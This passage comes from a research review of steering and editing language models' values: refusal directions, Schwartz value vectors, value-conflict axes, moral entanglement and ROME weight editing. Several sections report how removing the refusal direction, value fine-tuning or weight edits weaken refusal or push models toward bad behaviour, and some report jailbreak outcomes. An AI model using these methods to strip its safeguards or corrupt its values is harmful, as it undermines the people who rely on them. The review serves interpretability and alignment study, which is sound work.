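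A shared part could also explain some of the cone results. In two dimensions, the directions (1, 1) and (1, −1) are at right angles, but adding either one raises the first number by 1. If that number controls refusal, adding either direction will affect refusal. A shared part is harder to reconcile with the independent directions that Wollschläger and colleagues found, because removing one of them should have weakened the others. It probably explains much of refusal, but not all of it.

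### Refusing on instruction

Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026), in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, measured how many directions it takes to control refusal. For refusals that came from safety training, one direction was enough in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B, and adding more helped little. Different methods also found different directions that worked about equally well, as expected from the cone results.

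The researchers also instructed the models to refuse every request, including harmless ones such as a question about nuclear fission and fusion. Llama kept refusing even with five directions removed. Qwen refused less, but many of its replies became incoherent. The directions that controlled safety refusals had little effect on these instructed refusals in either model. A model can therefore lose its trained tendency to refuse harmful requests and still be able to refuse when told to.

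## Steering a model toward named human values

Several teams have tried to steer language models toward values such as tradition, security or personal success, which are broader than a single behaviour like refusal. They took their list of values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz.

### Ten values in a circle

Schwartz, in *Basic Human Values*, describes values as goals that people find desirable across many situations and use to judge actions, policies and other people. Everyone has many values but ranks them differently. The theory has ten basic values, most of which fall into four groups:

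| Group | Value | Goal |
|---|---|---|
| Openness to change | Self-direction | Independent thought and action |
| | Stimulation | Excitement, novelty and challenge |
| Self-enhancement | Achievement | Personal success by social standards |
| | Power | Status, and control over people and resources |
| Conservation | Security | Safety and stability |
| | Conformity | Restraint of impulses that would upset others or break social norms |
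| | Tradition | Respect for the customs of a culture or religion |
| Self-transcendence | Benevolence | The welfare of people close to oneself |
| | Universalism | Tolerance, and the welfare of all people and of nature |
| Between openness and self-enhancement | Hedonism | Pleasure for oneself |

Schwartz arranges the ten values in a circle. Neighbouring values reflect similar motives, so someone who pursues success often gains status as well. Values on opposite sides tend to conflict. For example, seeking novelty makes it harder to preserve old customs. Samples from 67 nations support this arrangement.

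Researchers often measure these values with the Portrait Values Questionnaire. Each item describes a person, such as a woman who thinks it is important to be rich, and respondents rate how similar they are to that person on a six-point scale. A language model can also fill it in, so researchers can compare its answers before and after steering.

### Two vectors for each value

Han, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, computed a direction for each of the ten values in several open chat models, mainly Qwen2.5-7B. They first had the model answer 26,334 questions that real users had asked chatbots, under two conditions. In the intrinsic condition, the model received only the question, so its answer reflected its tendencies from training. In the prompted condition, it also received a system prompt, placed before the conversation, telling it to prioritize one of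 the values.

A second model, GPT-4o-mini, labelled whether each answer expressed the value. The researchers averaged the residual stream over each answer's tokens and computed difference-in-means directions from the two groups. This gave an intrinsic vector and a prompted vector for each value at every layer.

The two groups of answers may differ in more than whether they express the value. For example, one answer labelled as expressing achievement gave advice on getting a higher salary, while one labelled as not expressing it gave advice on how to stop tying self-worth to productivity. Averaging over thousands of questions removes accidental differences, but if questions about careers get more answers that express achievement, the achievement vector will partly represent careers.

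The intrinsic and prompted vectors for the same value overlapped. To test what each contributes by itself, Han and colleagues removed from each vector the part that lies along the other. They then steered the model with each full vector and each remainder.

### What steering did to the scores

The table shows the average gains in Qwen2.5-7B across ten values and five languages. In the free-form version of the questionnaire, the model answered in its own words and GPT-4o scored the answers from 0 to 10.

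| Vector added | Six-point questionnaire | Free-form answers |
|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic | +1.74 | +0.98 |
| Prompted | +2.21 | +1.04 |
| Intrinsic, overlap removed | +0.47 | +0.48 |
| Prompted, overlap removed | +1.62 | +0.52 |

Both full vectors were therefore enough to change the model's answers. The changes were much larger on the questionnaire than in free-form answers. The intrinsic vector moved the questionnaire score by about 35% of the possible range and the free-form score by 10%. Han and colleagues had also used the questionnaire to choose the layer and strength of steering, so the questionnaire results may somewhat overstate the effect.

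When the researchers removed what the two vectors share, the intrinsic vector lost most of its effect on the questionnaire, while the prompted vector kept about three-quarters. This suggests that most of the intrinsic vector's effect comes from the shared part. The rest of the prompted vector includes a general tendency to comply with instructions.

The free-form results are more even. Each vector kept about half of its effect, so the prompted vector's extra strength may have more to do with filling in a questionnaire than with expressing a value. Steering with what was left of the prompted vector also produced repetitive text. In answers to written dilemmas, only 20% of two-word sequences were distinct, compared with 40% for what was left of the intrinsic vector. For achievement, the prompted remainder promoted words such as "achieve", "excellence" and "goal".

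Han and colleagues computed the vectors from English and also tested them in Chinese, Spanish, French and Korean. In Qwen2.5-7B, both full vectors raised questionnaire scores in all five languages, so they do more than promote certain English words. The transfer largely failed in the smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B, where the intrinsic vector raised scores by 0.80 in English but lowered them by 1.61 in Korean. In Llama-3.1-8B, the transfer worked in every language at one strength, but doubling the strength turned the gains in Chinese and Korean into losses.

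### From vectors to neurons

The researchers also looked for the MLP neurons that produce these vectors. They measured how far each neuron's output weights extended into the plane containing a value's intrinsic and prompted vectors. They kept the top 15% of neurons and sorted them by whether their output weights pointed mainly along the part the two vectors share or along the difference between them.

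Amplifying the shared neurons in Qwen2.5-7B raised questionnaire scores by 1.44 points on average, compared with 0.86 for the neurons specific to the prompted vector and 0.39 for those specific to the intrinsic vector. The shared neurons do not form a compact part of the model, since there were between 5,663 and 36,929 of them, depending on the cutoffs. An automated method for describing what neurons respond to found a recognizable connection to values in only about 5–9% of the neurons selected. Some of those connections were quite abstract, such as institutional risk for the value of security and collective welfare for universalism.

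### The circle inside the model

Han and colleagues then checked whether the ten shared directions, one for each value, formed Schwartz's circle. They used principal component analysis, which finds the few axes along which a set of vectors varies most. The first two axes accounted for 72.5% of the variance. They would account for only about 22% if the ten directions were unrelated, because unrelated directions in such a large space are almost at right angles to one another.

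On a plot of these two axes, the values clustered roughly by group. The four groups fitted Schwartz's diagram well (R² of about 0.6–0.7), and the ten individual values fitted it better than chance. The differences between the intrinsic and prompted vectors showed no such pattern.

This is good evidence that the shared directions capture what the values mean and how they relate, but weaker evidence that the model has priorities of its own. A network trained on human writing would learn that people who love tradition tend to be wary of novelty, and would need this to write convincingly about them, whatever its own answers favoured. Because the values form a circle, pushing toward one will also tend to push toward its neighbours and away from its opposites, so the ten vectors are not independent controls.

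### The cost of stronger steering

Stronger steering raised the questionnaire scores further, but it also lowered scores on MMLU, the test of broad knowledge. Han and colleagues therefore used the highest strength that lowered MMLU scores by less than 5 percentage points. Because they chose the strength to keep this loss small, the small loss is not evidence that values and knowledge are separate. By comparison, removing the refusal direction had changed MMLU scores by at most 1.4 points in the largest model of each family tested.

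The loss has two likely explanations. The value vectors may overlap with directions the model uses to answer factual questions, which would be entanglement in the strict sense. Or any push of that size, added at every token, may take the activations outside the range later layers can handle. Adding a random vector of the same length instead would help distinguish the two. If the second is the main reason, developers could avoid much of the damage by pushing less and only when necessary.

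### Steering only when a value is at stake

Jin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Value Alignment in Large Language Models through Controlled Value Vector Activation*, built ConVA, a method for steering a model toward a named value. When they simply asked GPT-4o for texts that did and did not express security, the two groups also differed in topic, and the positive examples were full of words like "digital" and "financial". To keep the topic the same, they had GPT-4o rewrite each positive example so that the characters acted on the opposite value in the same setting. The number of words shared between the two groups' 25 most frequent words rose from 3 to 17.

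Jin and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the model's activations for these texts and steered along the direction that the classifier used. Instead of adding a fixed amount, they calculated the smallest push ε that would make the classifier detect the value with a chosen probability P₀:

ε = [ln(P₀ / (1 − P₀)) − (w·h + b)] / ‖w‖

Here h is the activation, w and b are the classifier's weights and offset, and ‖w‖ is the length of w. Suppose P₀ is 0.95, which corresponds to a score of 2.94. If an activation scores −1 and ‖w‖ is 2, the push is 3.94 / 2 = 1.97. If the activation scores above 2.94, the method doesn't change it.

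The last part of ConVA is a gate. A separate, smaller language model estimates whether the user's query concerns a value, and ConVA steers only if it does.

In a small study with Llama-2-7B, three people judged that 79–87% of ConVA's answers put the target value first. The share was 30–43% when a prompt told the model to play someone with that value, and 47–52% with a fixed shift along a difference-in-means direction. ConVA worked about as well when the prompt told the model to go against the value.

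The gate preserved most of the model's accuracy on four MMLU subjects. The unsteered model answered 47.6% of questions correctly, compared with 27.2% when steered without the gate and 45.5% when steered with it. Guessing among four options gives 25%, so steering removed about 90% of the model's advantage over guessing without the gate and about 9% with it.

However, the gate protects abilities mostly by turning the steering off. Jin and colleagues tested abilities on subjects they considered unrelated to any of the ten values, including astronomy and, more debatably, business ethics. A doctor who asks how to weigh a patient's wishes against the risks of a treatment needs both a value judgement and accurate medical knowledge. The gate should open for that question, so the model would answer with the steering on. The 45.5% doesn't show how much medical knowledge the model would keep in that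 case. The result without the gate is a better guide, and it suggests heavy damage.

In Schwartz's theory, values hold across situations, so a person who cares about security may show it both when choosing a route and when storing a password. But a model steered by ConVA would show the value only where the gate detected that it was relevant.

ConVA's vectors matched Schwartz's theory less well than those of Han and colleagues. Vectors for values in the same group were similar, but so were vectors for some values that should conflict, such as security and self-direction. The two teams used different models and different ways of finding the vectors, so the cause of the difference is unclear.

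### Editing value neurons

Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding How Value Neurons Shape the Generation of Specified Values in LLMs*, intervened on individual neurons with a method called ValueLocate. For each of Schwartz's four groups of values, they wrote descriptions of people who held those values or their opposite. They then prompted the model to answer questions about everyday situations as the person described. They counted a neuron as supporting a value if it was active at least 3 percentage points more often under the value than under its opposite, and as opposing the value if the gap was at least that large in the other direction.

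They steered the model by amplifying the supporting neurons and suppressing the opposing ones while it ran, without changing its weights. They amplified the weakest selected neurons by only about 6%. Fewer than 0.4% of the neurons in Llama-3.1-8B qualified, mostly in the middle layers, where the vectors of Han and colleagues also worked best.

After the edit, the model's answers scored between 4.08 and 4.68 out of 5 for the four groups of values, 0.2–0.3 points higher than with the best of three other ways of choosing neurons. Editing the same number of random neurons had no substantial effect. These results support the claim that the selected neurons influence how the model expresses values. But Su and colleagues found these neurons by having the model play a role, so some may be involved in role-play or following instructions more than in any value the model expresses unprompted.

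There is little evidence on specificity. Su and colleagues acknowledge that they did not evaluate fluency, coherence, factual accuracy or reasoning. In one experiment, they had GPT-4o rate the quality of the text, which fell as they lowered the threshold and edited more neurons. They chose the 3-point threshold because quality levelled off there while the value scores were still fairly high. All three teams found a similar trade-off, but ValueLocate's results don't show how much ability the model lost.

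### Saying and doing

When a steered model rates itself as very similar to a power-loving person, the steering may have changed only how the model describes itself. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) describes this problem using the distinction in economics between stated and revealed preferences. A model's stated preferences are the principles it gives when asked general questions, and its revealed preferences are the choices it makes in concrete situations.

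Models' answers to values questionnaires show some consistency. *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?* (Moore, Deshpande and Yang, 2024) found that large models answered fairly consistently across paraphrases, formats and languages, though less so on controversial topics such as euthanasia. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gave 106 models survey-based scenarios and found that each model's answers varied from run to run around a stable centre. These stable answers may still have little influence on what a model does outside the questionnaire.

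How closely a model's stated and revealed preferences agree depends partly on the question format. *Mind the Gap* (2026) found that stated rankings matched forced choices in scenarios much better when models could give a neutral answer to the abstract questions. When models could also avoid choosing in the scenarios, many kept answering "depends" or "equal preference", and the correlation fell to around zero or below. Some apparent revealed preferences may therefore exist only because the test forces a choice.

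Knowing what a value calls for also differs from acting on it. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) found that models were consistently worse at acting as someone who held a value than at picking the action that best reflected it, though the largest drop was only 6.6%, for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Open-ended answers avoid some of the problems of a questionnaire, but in these experiments another language model usually judged them. In *VALUEFLOW*, Kim, Hyeon and colleagues (2026) had several models rate how strongly texts supported or opposed a value. The ratings disagreed about whether a text was for or against the value 48% of the time. When the models ranked texts against each other instead, the disagreement rate fell to 29%. The 1-to-5 ratings in ValueLocate and the free-form scores reported by Han and colleagues are more exposed to this problem than direct comparisons between two answers.

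Han and colleagues directly compared steered and unsteered answers to a set of dilemmas, and the steered answers generally expressed the target value more strongly. In one dilemma, a manager has to decide whether to ask an employee with problems at home to work extra hours. The unsteered answer included a private talk, flexible hours and perhaps a later deadline. The answer steered toward benevolence made the model's priorities clearer by first stating that the manager should not ask, but the practical advice hardly changed. When the researchers repeated the comparisons with other judges, the judges agreed only moderately, although the overall trends held.

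The best evidence of a change in behaviour comes from MACHIAVELLI, a set of text-based games in which a player's choices can involve seeking power or breaking ethical rules. Han and colleagues steered Qwen2.5-7B while it played:

| Behaviour in the games | Power vector, intrinsic | Power vector, prompted | Benevolence vector, intrinsic | Benevolence vector, prompted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seeking power | +6.6% | +11.3% | −3.2% | −3.1% |
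| Breaking ethical rules | +9.0% | +12.3% | −9.8% | −7.5% |

These changes are relative to the unsteered model. The vectors affected both the model's choices in the games and its descriptions of itself, always in the expected direction. The changes were modest, and the test covered only one model and two of the ten values.

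## Changing one priority without changing the others

A developer who wants a model to protect privacy more strongly probably doesn't want to make it less honest. Steering toward one of Schwartz's values tends to shift neighbouring values too. A questionnaire that rates values one at a time gives little evidence of which value the model will prioritize when two conflict. Ten values form 45 pairs that can conflict. Raising one value should affect the nine pairs that include it and leave the other 36 unchanged.

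### Scoring a conflict between two values

In *Constitutional Value Potentials*, Che and Wu (2026) looked for a common structure behind such conflicts. They wrote 379 requests that each set two values against each other without naming them. For example, one user asks how to knock down a wasp nest that night, which sets helpfulness against harmlessness. Some system prompts told the model which value to put first, and they ran the same requests with the order reversed. Other system prompts gave no order. Another language model, Kimi K2.6, scored how well each answer preserved each value on a scale from 0 to 100. The outcome is the difference between the two scores, from −100 to 100.

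The study covered five open chat models and ten values: honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, privacy, fairness, wellbeing, transparency, non-manipulation, compliance with an operator's rules, and autonomy (respect for the user's choices). The requests covered 16 of the 45 possible pairs of values.

For each pair, Che and Wu fitted a direction that predicted the outcome from the model's activations. They then found the single axis that best summarized all these directions, and gave every value a number on it, called a loading. The predicted outcome of a conflict between values i and j, which they call the priority margin, is

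m = (λᵢ − λⱼ) z

Here λᵢ and λⱼ are the two loadings, and z is how far the current activation extends along the shared axis. A positive margin favours value i. The loadings stay fixed while z changes with every request and answer. The method also allows several axes, with each value having a loading on every axis.

### Three values on one axis

Suppose, with invented numbers, that researchers have data on two conflicts. The gap in loadings is 0.9 between harmlessness and helpfulness, and 0.6 between honesty and helpfulness. Che and Wu require the loadings to add up to zero, which gives 0.4 for harmlessness, 0.1 for honesty and −0.5 for helpfulness. The gap between harmlessness and honesty must then be 0.3, even though the researchers have no data on that conflict.

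| Conflict | Gap in loadings | Margin at z = 2 | Margin at z = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness over helpfulness | 0.9 | 1.8 | −0.9 |
| Honesty over helpfulness | 0.6 | 1.2 | −0.6 |
| Harmlessness over honesty | 0.3 | 0.6 | −0.3 |

Suppose a developer wants honesty to take priority over harmlessness, with both still taking priority over helpfulness. Steering along the axis changes z, and only a negative z puts honesty ahead of harmlessness. But a negative z also puts helpfulness ahead of both. By steering along this axis, the developer can strengthen, weaken or reverse all three priorities together, but can't reverse one alone.

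Raising honesty's loading from 0.1 to 0.6 would do what the developer wants. At z = 2, honesty would beat helpfulness by 2.2 and harmlessness by 0.4, and harmlessness would still beat helpfulness by 1.8. However, the loadings are numbers in the researchers' description of the model, and nobody has shown that the model stores them anywhere an editor could change them. Steering could also separate the values if they differed along a second axis.

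### Predicting conflicts without any examples

Che and Wu tested the description by leaving out one pair at a time, computing the loadings from the others, and predicting the outcomes for the missing pair. They measured success with AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen answer favouring one value scores higher than a randomly chosen answer favouring the other. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking. They calculated AUROC separately for each order of priorities, so that a readout could not score well merely by detecting which value the system prompt had put first.

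The average AUROC ranged from 0.69 to 0.81 across the five models, so the loadings contain information about conflicts that were not used to find them. However, the readout used activations from the whole answer, so some of its success may have come from what the model had already written.

In a further test, the researchers read the three Qwen2.5 models' activations at the end of the prompt, before the models generated an answer. They used examples from the target pair to fit how strongly that pair depended on the shared axis. The AUROC was 0.79–0.88, compared with 0.68–0.70 for a classifier that used only the text. These results aren't directly comparable with those of the earlier test, because this one combined both orders of priorities. But they show that the models' activations already contained information about which value would win.

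Prediction worked best for conflicts involving helpfulness or autonomy. Their directions were fairly close to the shared axis (cosines of 0.33–0.65), while those for conflicts between two protective values, such as honesty and privacy, were farther from it (0–0.32). The axis seems mainly to represent a contrast between protecting someone and doing what the user wants. Removing the refusal direction from Qwen2.5-7B's activations left most of the predictive signal, so the axis is not simply the refusal direction.

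The method also made clear mistakes when Che and Wu used only their original ten pairs, ranking honesty and fairness in the wrong order relative to privacy. When they repeated the calculation for honesty and privacy on random resamples of the requests, it gave the wrong order 88% of the time in Qwen2.5-14B. The ten pairs compared privacy only with autonomy, so the method could compare privacy with honesty only through a chain of other values. Adding six pairs helped.

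In two models, the direction for the conflict between fairness and privacy was almost perpendicular to the shared axis, so no choice of loadings could describe it well. For the same reason, steering along that direction might change how the model ranks fairness against privacy without changing its other priorities, but Che and Wu did not test this.

### Steering one conflict moves the others

They steered Qwen2.5-7B on eight of the original ten pairs, with no order of priorities in the system prompt. At every token, they set the activation's component along a direction to a fixed positive value in one run and to the matching negative value in another. The swing is the average outcome in the positive run minus the average in the negative run, and can be at most 200 points.

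Directions composed from the other pairs produced an average swing of 42.8 points, compared with 59.0 for directions fitted to the pair itself and 3.2 for random directions. The composed directions had nearly three-quarters of the fitted directions' effect without using any examples of the conflict they changed. Answers became slightly less coherent, scoring about 85 out of 100, compared with 88 under random steering.

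Che and Wu took the directions fitted to the ten pairs and applied each direction to all ten conflicts. Of the 90 tests that used a direction from a different pair, 86% produced a swing of more than 10 points toward the value that the researchers' rules put first. Most of the 90 should have shown little effect if the values were separate parts. A developer who steers with a direction fitted to privacy and autonomy, for example, would usually also shift the balance between harmlessness and helpfulness. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) uses a similar grid to record how steering each of many behaviours changes the rest.

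The shared axis was also about as effective as directions fitted to individual conflicts. It produced an average swing of 52.1 points across the ten conflicts, compared with 50.4 for the fitted directions.

The choice of conflicts explains part of this result. Nine of the ten pairs set some other value against helpfulness or autonomy, so anything that made the model less inclined to do what the user asked would shift all nine in the same direction. The 86% is good evidence that these protective values strengthen and weaken together when they conflict with the user's wishes. It is much weaker evidence that honesty cannot be separated from privacy, because none of the ten pairs set those two values against each other. The steering tests also covered only one layer of one model, and a single language model judged all the answers.

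Other evidence suggests that models have more than one moral dimension. In *Probing Ethical Framework Representations in Large Language Models*, Xu, Rusnak and Kaplan (2026) trained probes on six models, with 4 to 72 billion weights, using moral questions about duties, consequences, character, justice and everyday moral intuition. Probes trained on duties partly worked for character, while probes trained on everyday intuition did little better than chance on justice. If the models represented only a general sense of good and bad, a probe trained on one kind of question should have worked about equally well on the others.

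Because the five kinds overlapped, Xu and colleagues argued that training cannot target one in isolation. However, they didn't try to change any of them, and later checks showed that their probes had partly relied on the wording of the test questions.

### When moral worth affects grammar and price

In some models, changing a moral direction also affects judgments unrelated to morality. Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026), in *Value Entanglement*, started with 17 sentences about actions that ranged from very good to very bad. They wrote four versions of each with increasing numbers of grammatical errors, and four more that mentioned a cheap or expensive object in the background. In one set, a kidney donor notices a nurse's watch, which ranges from a $25 Casio to a Patek Philippe.

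People kept these judgments separate. Their ratings of morality and grammar had a correlation of 0.05, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, compared with 0.48 for Qwen2.5-7B. On a scale from −10 to 10, people rated the grammar of a sentence about abandoning children at a rest stop 8.22, while the model rated it −3.77. The model's ratings of what the objects were worth correlated more strongly with the morality of the sentence (0.73) than with the actual prices (0.30).

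Qwen2.5-7B's ratings of grammar and price shifted with moral content, but its moral ratings hardly changed with grammar or price and agreed almost perfectly with people's (0.97). A developer who tested only moral judgment would therefore have found nothing wrong.

Cho and colleagues tested whether the models were just responding to unusual or unpleasant sentences. In Qwen2.5-7B, morality and grammar still correlated at 0.40 after the researchers matched how predictable the sentences were at each level of error. Pleasant and unpleasant scenes with no moral content had little effect on grammar ratings in most models, but they affected price ratings in 8 of the 19 models where morality and price were entangled. Part of the effect on price ratings may therefore come from a broader sense of good and bad.

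To find out whether moral information was causing the errors, the researchers intervened on a difference-in-means direction for morality. Ordinary ablation did not change moral ratings reliably, for reasons they could not explain, so they subtracted twice as much:

h′ = h − 2(h·v̂)v̂

The intervention reverses the activation's position along the direction instead of setting it to zero. In Qwen2.5-7B, it made grammar ratings more accurate and, at the best layer, raised the correlation between rated and actual price from 0.20 to 0.55. Ratings of animal sizes, state temperatures and wet weather did not change, so the effect was fairly specific to judgments of value.

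But the repair also damaged the model's moral judgment. On a separate set of moral scenarios, the correlation between the model's judgments and people's ratings fell from 0.92 to 0.68. Reversing a direction is a larger disturbance than removing it, so the experiment doesn't show that the model would judge prices better if the moral information were missing.

Asking models to reason step by step before giving a rating usually worked too, without any change to their activations. The table gives the correlation between moral ratings and the other rating in several models:

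| Other rating | Model | Direct answer | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.48 | 0.16 |
| Grammar | Gemma-3-27B | 0.40 | 0.09 |
| Price | Qwen2.5-72B | 0.57 | −0.09 |
| Price | Qwen3-14B | 0.76 | −0.03 |
| Price | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.73 | 0.68 |
| Price | Gemma-2-27B | 0.56 | 0.69 |

Reasoning removed any significant correlation for grammar in all 11 models that had shown one, and for price in 15 of 19. Adding a few sample ratings to the prompt helped less, and it strengthened the link between morality and grammar in 10 of the 11 models.

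Most of these models can evidently judge grammar and price well, but moral content interferes with their judgments when they answer without reasoning first. An edit to a moral direction might therefore disturb price judgments in immediate answers but not in reasoned ones, so a test of the edit's specificity should include both kinds of answer.

The largest recent closed models that Cho and colleagues tested, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, showed almost no entanglement even in direct answers. The researchers could not examine those models' activations, so the models may still contain the overlap and correct for it in later processing.

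### Training a model toward one value

Fine-tuning a model toward one value can also change others. In *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour*, Arora, Schluter and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight open models toward each of 15 traits they call values, including honesty, justice, creativity and deception. They took existing pairs of answers to the same question and kept those in which only one answer expressed the target value. They then trained the models on these pairs with direct preference optimization, which makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one. In the main tests, a system prompt also told the model to express the value.

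Another language model listed the values it found in the trained models' answers to 6,360 prompts about political issues. Models trained toward creativity also expressed innovation, those trained toward justice expressed fairness, and those trained toward honesty expressed respect and transparency. Some of this overlap is to be expected, because a judge that labels an answer creative will often label it innovative too.

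The changes in refusal are harder to explain by overlapping labels. Arora and colleagues gave the models 500 harmful instructions. Training toward empathy, honesty, legality or privacy made the models refuse more often. Training toward violence or deception made them refuse less often, and training toward creativity reduced refusals even more. Training toward any of the 15 values also made the models express more empathy and validate the user's feelings more. A developer who trained a writing assistant to be more creative could therefore also make it more sympathetic and less likely to refuse harmful instructions.

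Scores on MMLU and GSM8K, which test knowledge and school maths, hardly changed. This is only weak evidence that values are easier to separate from abilities than from one another, because fine-tuning alone had little effect on models that had already had some post-training. It raised the share of their answers expressing the target value from about 3% to about 4%, and most of the overall change in behaviour came from the system prompt. A larger change to the weights might affect a model's abilities more.

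### Reading a preference and changing a choice

If existing value directions are hard to separate, a developer might look for a more general signal of what a model prefers and try to use it to control the model's choices. *The Value Axis* (Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey, 2026) reports a candidate in Qwen3-8B. The paper uses "value" in the reinforcement learning sense of how likely the current course is to succeed, not in the moral sense.

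The researchers found the direction using conversations in which an assistant had to work out a hidden rule, such as "include a dash", from feedback of +1 or −1. After the assistant had learned the rule, they compared its activations just before and just after it satisfied the rule in its next paragraph. On maths problems, activations along this direction dropped when the model was about to abandon an approach. Steering upward along the direction made the model less likely to change course, and steering downward made it more likely.

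The researchers then trained 50 copies of the model, each to prefer a different word. They placed each option in the model's own answer and measured activations along the direction. The preferred word had the highest activation 21% of the time before training and 36% afterward, so the direction had come to partly reflect the preference.

However, the researchers couldn't use this direction to control which word the model chose. They steered the original model's activations for one option in the user's list. The model chose that option about 38% of the time without steering, and less often under strong steering, whether positive or negative. Steering with a related direction, found by comparing text from before and after the first positive feedback, raised the share from 37.7% to 44.1%.

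One likely reason is that the value axis tracks how well the model's own answer is going, and the model has not started its answer when it reads the user's list. Jiang and colleagues had also found that training barely changed the readout at that position. The failed test therefore does not rule out steering with this direction elsewhere.

Berg and Kaiser (2026), in *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, found a direction that did affect choices. They found it by comparing activations for passages about pleasant states, such as contentment, with those for unpleasant ones, such as dread. They then had a model write about two meaningless places with names like "Zone K7" and "Zone M2". They ran the finished text through the model again, steering only during the passages about one zone. With the steering off, they asked the model to choose where to continue.

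Positive steering made the model favour the steered zone over the other, and negative steering did the reverse. The visible text was identical in every condition, so the effect must have come from activations the model had stored while processing it. The effect was robust in five of the seven models tested. In OLMo-2-32B, it was nearly absent before post-training and emerged mainly during preference optimization.

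The steering seemed to change the model's estimate of how good the zone was, regardless of who was choosing. It changed the model's own choice about as much when the passages described visits by someone called Maya as when they described the model's own visits. It also changed the model's prediction of what a third person, who had never been to either zone, would choose.

This is much like moving the target in the maze network. Berg and Kaiser made one option more attractive to a model that already tended to choose attractive options, so they did not give it a new value.

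## Editing values in the weights

Editing a model's weights changes it permanently, so no one has to keep changing its activations as it runs, as steering requires. The best-known editing methods were built to change single facts, such as which city a landmark is in. Researchers have since tried similar edits on moral behaviour and looked for a part of the weights that holds a model's safety training.

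### A layer as a store of facts

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which locates a fact in a language model and then overwrites it. The paper treats a fact as a subject, a relation and an object, such as "the Space Needle", "is in the city of" and "Seattle".

Causal tracing locates facts by running the model three times on each prompt. The first run records the model's activations. The second adds random noise to the vectors for the subject's name, which usually makes the correct answer unlikely. The third keeps the noise but restores one activation from the first run. If the correct answer becomes likely again, that activation carries information about the fact.

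In GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, the noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points across 1,000 facts. Restoring a single activation in layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. Most of the effect at that token came from the MLPs in the middle layers.

ROME treats the second weight matrix of one such MLP, W, as a store of keys and values. The input to the matrix is a key k that represents the subject, and the output Wk is a value that holds information about it. To find the key for the Space Needle, the researchers averaged the inputs to W over 50 short texts that ended with its name. To make the model answer "Paris", they searched for an output vector v* that had this effect when it replaced the layer's normal output, while hardly changing how the model completed "The Space Needle is a". They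 then changed the matrix so that the key k* returned the new value:

W′ = W + (v* − Wk*)(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ / (k*ᵀC⁻¹k*)

The matrix C summarizes the keys that occur in ordinary text, and using it makes the edit disturb less of what the layer already stores. The edit is called rank-one because it is one column of numbers multiplied by one row. The column determines what the edit adds to the output, and the row determines which keys trigger that addition.

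Suppose keys and values have only two numbers each and C has no effect. The Space Needle's key is (1, 0), its old value is (3, 0) and its new value is (0, 3). The edit adds (−3, 3) to the output for this key. It adds nothing for a subject with the key (0, 1), but adds 60% of (−3, 3) for one with the key (0.6, 0.8). The edit is therefore specific to the Space Needle only to the extent that other subjects' keys differ from its key.

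In practice, the edits were quite specific. Researchers inserted 7,500 false facts into GPT-2 XL, one at a time. After each edit, they tested whether the model gave the new object a higher probability than the old one. It did in 100% of cases, and in 96.4% when they reworded the prompt. For similar subjects, whose object should not have changed, the model still gave the correct object the higher probability 75.4% of the time, compared with 78.1% before editing. Fine-tuning on the new fact worked just as often on the original prompt but reduced the figure for similar subjects to 40.4%.

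ROME changes only one fact at a time, though, and only in one direction. If an edit makes the model say that the Space Needle is in Paris, changing what it names as Seattle's iconic landmark takes a second edit. Meng and colleagues did not study other kinds of belief, such as logical or numerical knowledge.

### Finding a fact and changing it

On average, ROME worked best in the layers that causal tracing had picked out, which seemed to confirm that the facts were stored there. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) checked this for each of 652 facts in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, by comparing the strength of the tracing result at a layer with the success of an edit to that layer.

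Tracing results and editing success were almost unrelated. At layer 6, ROME's default layer in GPT-J, their correlation was slightly negative (−0.13). Across layers, the choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing result raised this to 94.8%.

Part of the reason is that ROME's average success was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain. But the result also held where success varied more. The researchers tried four editing methods on five tasks, including erasing a fact and strengthening it. The choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation in success on average, and tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points.

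Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a given fact, though only some do. Because each layer adds to the residual stream, an edit to one layer can override what other layers contribute. Researchers who find where a model represents a value therefore may not have found the best place to change it, and a successful edit doesn't prove that the value was stored in the weights they edited.

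### Moral choices written as facts

A country's capital suits ROME's format because the country's name supplies a key and the answer is a single word. Side effects are easy to check by asking the model for the capitals of other countries. Honesty has no such key, because the situations that call for it have no subject in common. A model might show honesty by admitting that a program failed its tests, mentioning the rust on a car it is helping to sell, or declining to guess a date. Each situation calls for a different output, and making one edit per situation would never cover them all.

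Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Steer2Edit*, tried to edit refusal with AlphaEdit, a fact editor with a constraint meant to protect existing behaviour. They edited one MLP layer of Llama-2-7B-Chat, using activations from harmful requests as the keys and outputs from refusals as the values. The model's refusal rate under two jailbreak attacks rose only from 49.9% to 50.3%. The researchers attribute this to the constraint and to editing a single layer, since refusal depends on many layers. The test therefore doesn't show that every fact editor would fail.

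Huang, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Model Editing as a Double-Edged Sword*, had more success with moral choices. They used a short description of a situation as the subject and an action as the object. One situation was discussing contributions to a group project, where the good action was to give teammates credit and the bad one was to exaggerate one's own work. In a second version, the subject was an action and the object was a moral judgement of it. They tested edits toward both good and bad behaviour on 1,001 scenarios.

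ROME and a restricted form of fine-tuning were highly effective at changing the behaviour they targeted. When a model's weights were not available, the new behaviour could only be specified in the prompt. Prompting worked better for good behaviour than for bad, and newer models were generally harder to corrupt.

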